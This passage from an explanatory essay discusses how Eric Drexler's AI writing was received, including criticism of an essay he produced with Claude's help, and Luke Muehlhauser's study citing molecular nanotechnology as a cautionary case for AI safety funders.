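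Ngo had several conversations with Drexler and changed his summary in response to Drexler's comments. Shah also discussed the report with him further. The complaint is therefore too broad if it means that Drexler ignored everyone. He may have preferred private conversation to public threads, which helped the reviewers who could talk to him but left other readers with a list of objections and no reply.

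People deciding whether to act on Drexler's AI advice need to know what happens if companies build agents anyway. Nanotechnology is irrelevant to that question, which matters more for the reception of his AI work than a mistaken date in a 1995 forecast.

#### The essay he wrote with Claude

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* condensed twenty-seven articles from two years into one to make Drexler's work easier to approach. Near the end, he explained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had identified and summarised the series' central ideas, and that he had then guided further versions and edited the result.

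Some readers strongly disliked the essay. One asked whether it was "AI slop" and said an AI-text detector had flagged it as substantially machine-written. He or she called it "pretty seriously unreadable" and full of large metaphors that never explained how anything worked. Another went through it sentence by sentence and decided it wasn't worth deciphering. Cotton-Barratt had originally suggested the essay as a starting point, but changed the guide after seeing these reactions. The first critic accepted that the essay probably wasn't typical of Drexler's writing over his career.

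Clark reacted very differently to the same essay, quoting it at length and telling his readers why the argument mattered. He already knew Drexler's earlier work and recommended the 2018 London talk, so he could probably supply much of what the essay left out. Familiarity also mattered for Cotton-Barratt, who said he had valued the essay mainly because it showed him how ideas he already knew fitted together.

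One of the disputed sentences in the essay is "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". A critic called this flatly false, since a salesman may want to sell as many goods as possible. In 2019 Drexler had made a narrower and more defensible claim, that developers can train a system for a limited task and penalise it for using more resources than it needs. The essay summarised this claim without mentioning the limited task or the penalty, and the critic was right to object to that version.

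Drexler had described this problem in *When Ideas Round to False*. He argued that complex ideas lose their conditions as they spread, and that the simpler version can replace the original even if it is false. His example was nanotechnology, where he thinks a cruder version of his proposal replaced it and derailed the field.

The nanotechnology dispute may have harmed his AI work indirectly by changing how he writes. *Engines of Creation* was vivid and popular, and phrases from it such as "gray goo" followed him for decades. That experience gave him good reason to avoid slogans and keep every qualification, even if fewer people finish the text. Nothing Drexler has published confirms this explanation, and the book he wrote for general readers in 2013 counts against it. He may also just prefer abstraction, since *Nanosystems* was already demanding and came out long before most of the controversy.

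### Nanotechnology as a warning to funders

Nanotechnology also gave funders of AI safety an example of how not to start a field. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how philanthropists had helped young fields grow. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy and chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI, where he thought the funder was most likely to use the lessons soon. His summary for Open Philanthropy's blog, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), lists eight fields, including molecular nanotechnology.

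He discussed nanotechnology together with cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields had grown unusually slowly, and he saw the same pattern in each. Their supporters courted the public before doing much technical work, which annoyed established scientists who thought something unproven was getting more attention than their own research. The supporters also disparaged those scientists, who might otherwise have supplied recruits and grants but instead worked to keep them out.

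In the comparable case of bioethics, American doctors had neglected much of medical ethics, and scholars from other subjects took it up. Foundations paid for research centres, conferences and fellowships, and Muehlhauser estimated that $10–20 million over little more than a decade played a major part in transforming the subject. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

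Drexler could not have built a field the way the bioethicists did, even if he had been more tactful, because chemistry already had its own experts. Foundations can start a field of ethics by paying people to think and meet, but producing a molecular machine also requires laboratories. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand research towards atomically precise manufacturing.

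Muehlhauser allowed that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth, and he was very uncertain whether the hostility had made any difference. His detailed examples of exclusion all come from cryonics, and mostly from a cryonicist's account. He had also studied nanotechnology only quickly. He dated the National Nanotechnology Initiative three years too late, and he described the field in terms of Drexler's 1986 assemblers rather than the factories Drexler proposed later.

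Still, the study shows that at least one major AI safety funder considered nanotechnology as a possible warning. Whether the warning changed any grant is unknown. Funders had other reasons to pay for academic posts and technical research, since Muehlhauser found that such obvious methods often work. In 2019 Alexander wrote that AI safety had matured enough to gain more from academic respectability than from public alarm. Someone who had learned from nanotechnology might have reached the same conclusion, but Alexander didn't mention nanotechnology, and the research institutes and companies he named had grown up for many different reasons.

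Open Philanthropy's reluctance to support APM itself also had little to do with Drexler's manners or his missed dates. Its staff thought policy research might achieve little without agreement on whether APM was feasible, and they noted that earlier attempts to reach agreement had run into difficulty. They weren't sure that faster progress would be good for the world, because the technology could make weapons much easier to produce. The people they interviewed also thought that, barring a secret crash programme, a sudden dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, so a funder could wait.

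Open Philanthropy's doubts about nanotechnology also did not extend to FHI, where Drexler worked on AI. In 2018, the year after Muehlhauser used molecular nanotechnology as an example of failure, Open Philanthropy gave FHI far more money than it had in 2017.
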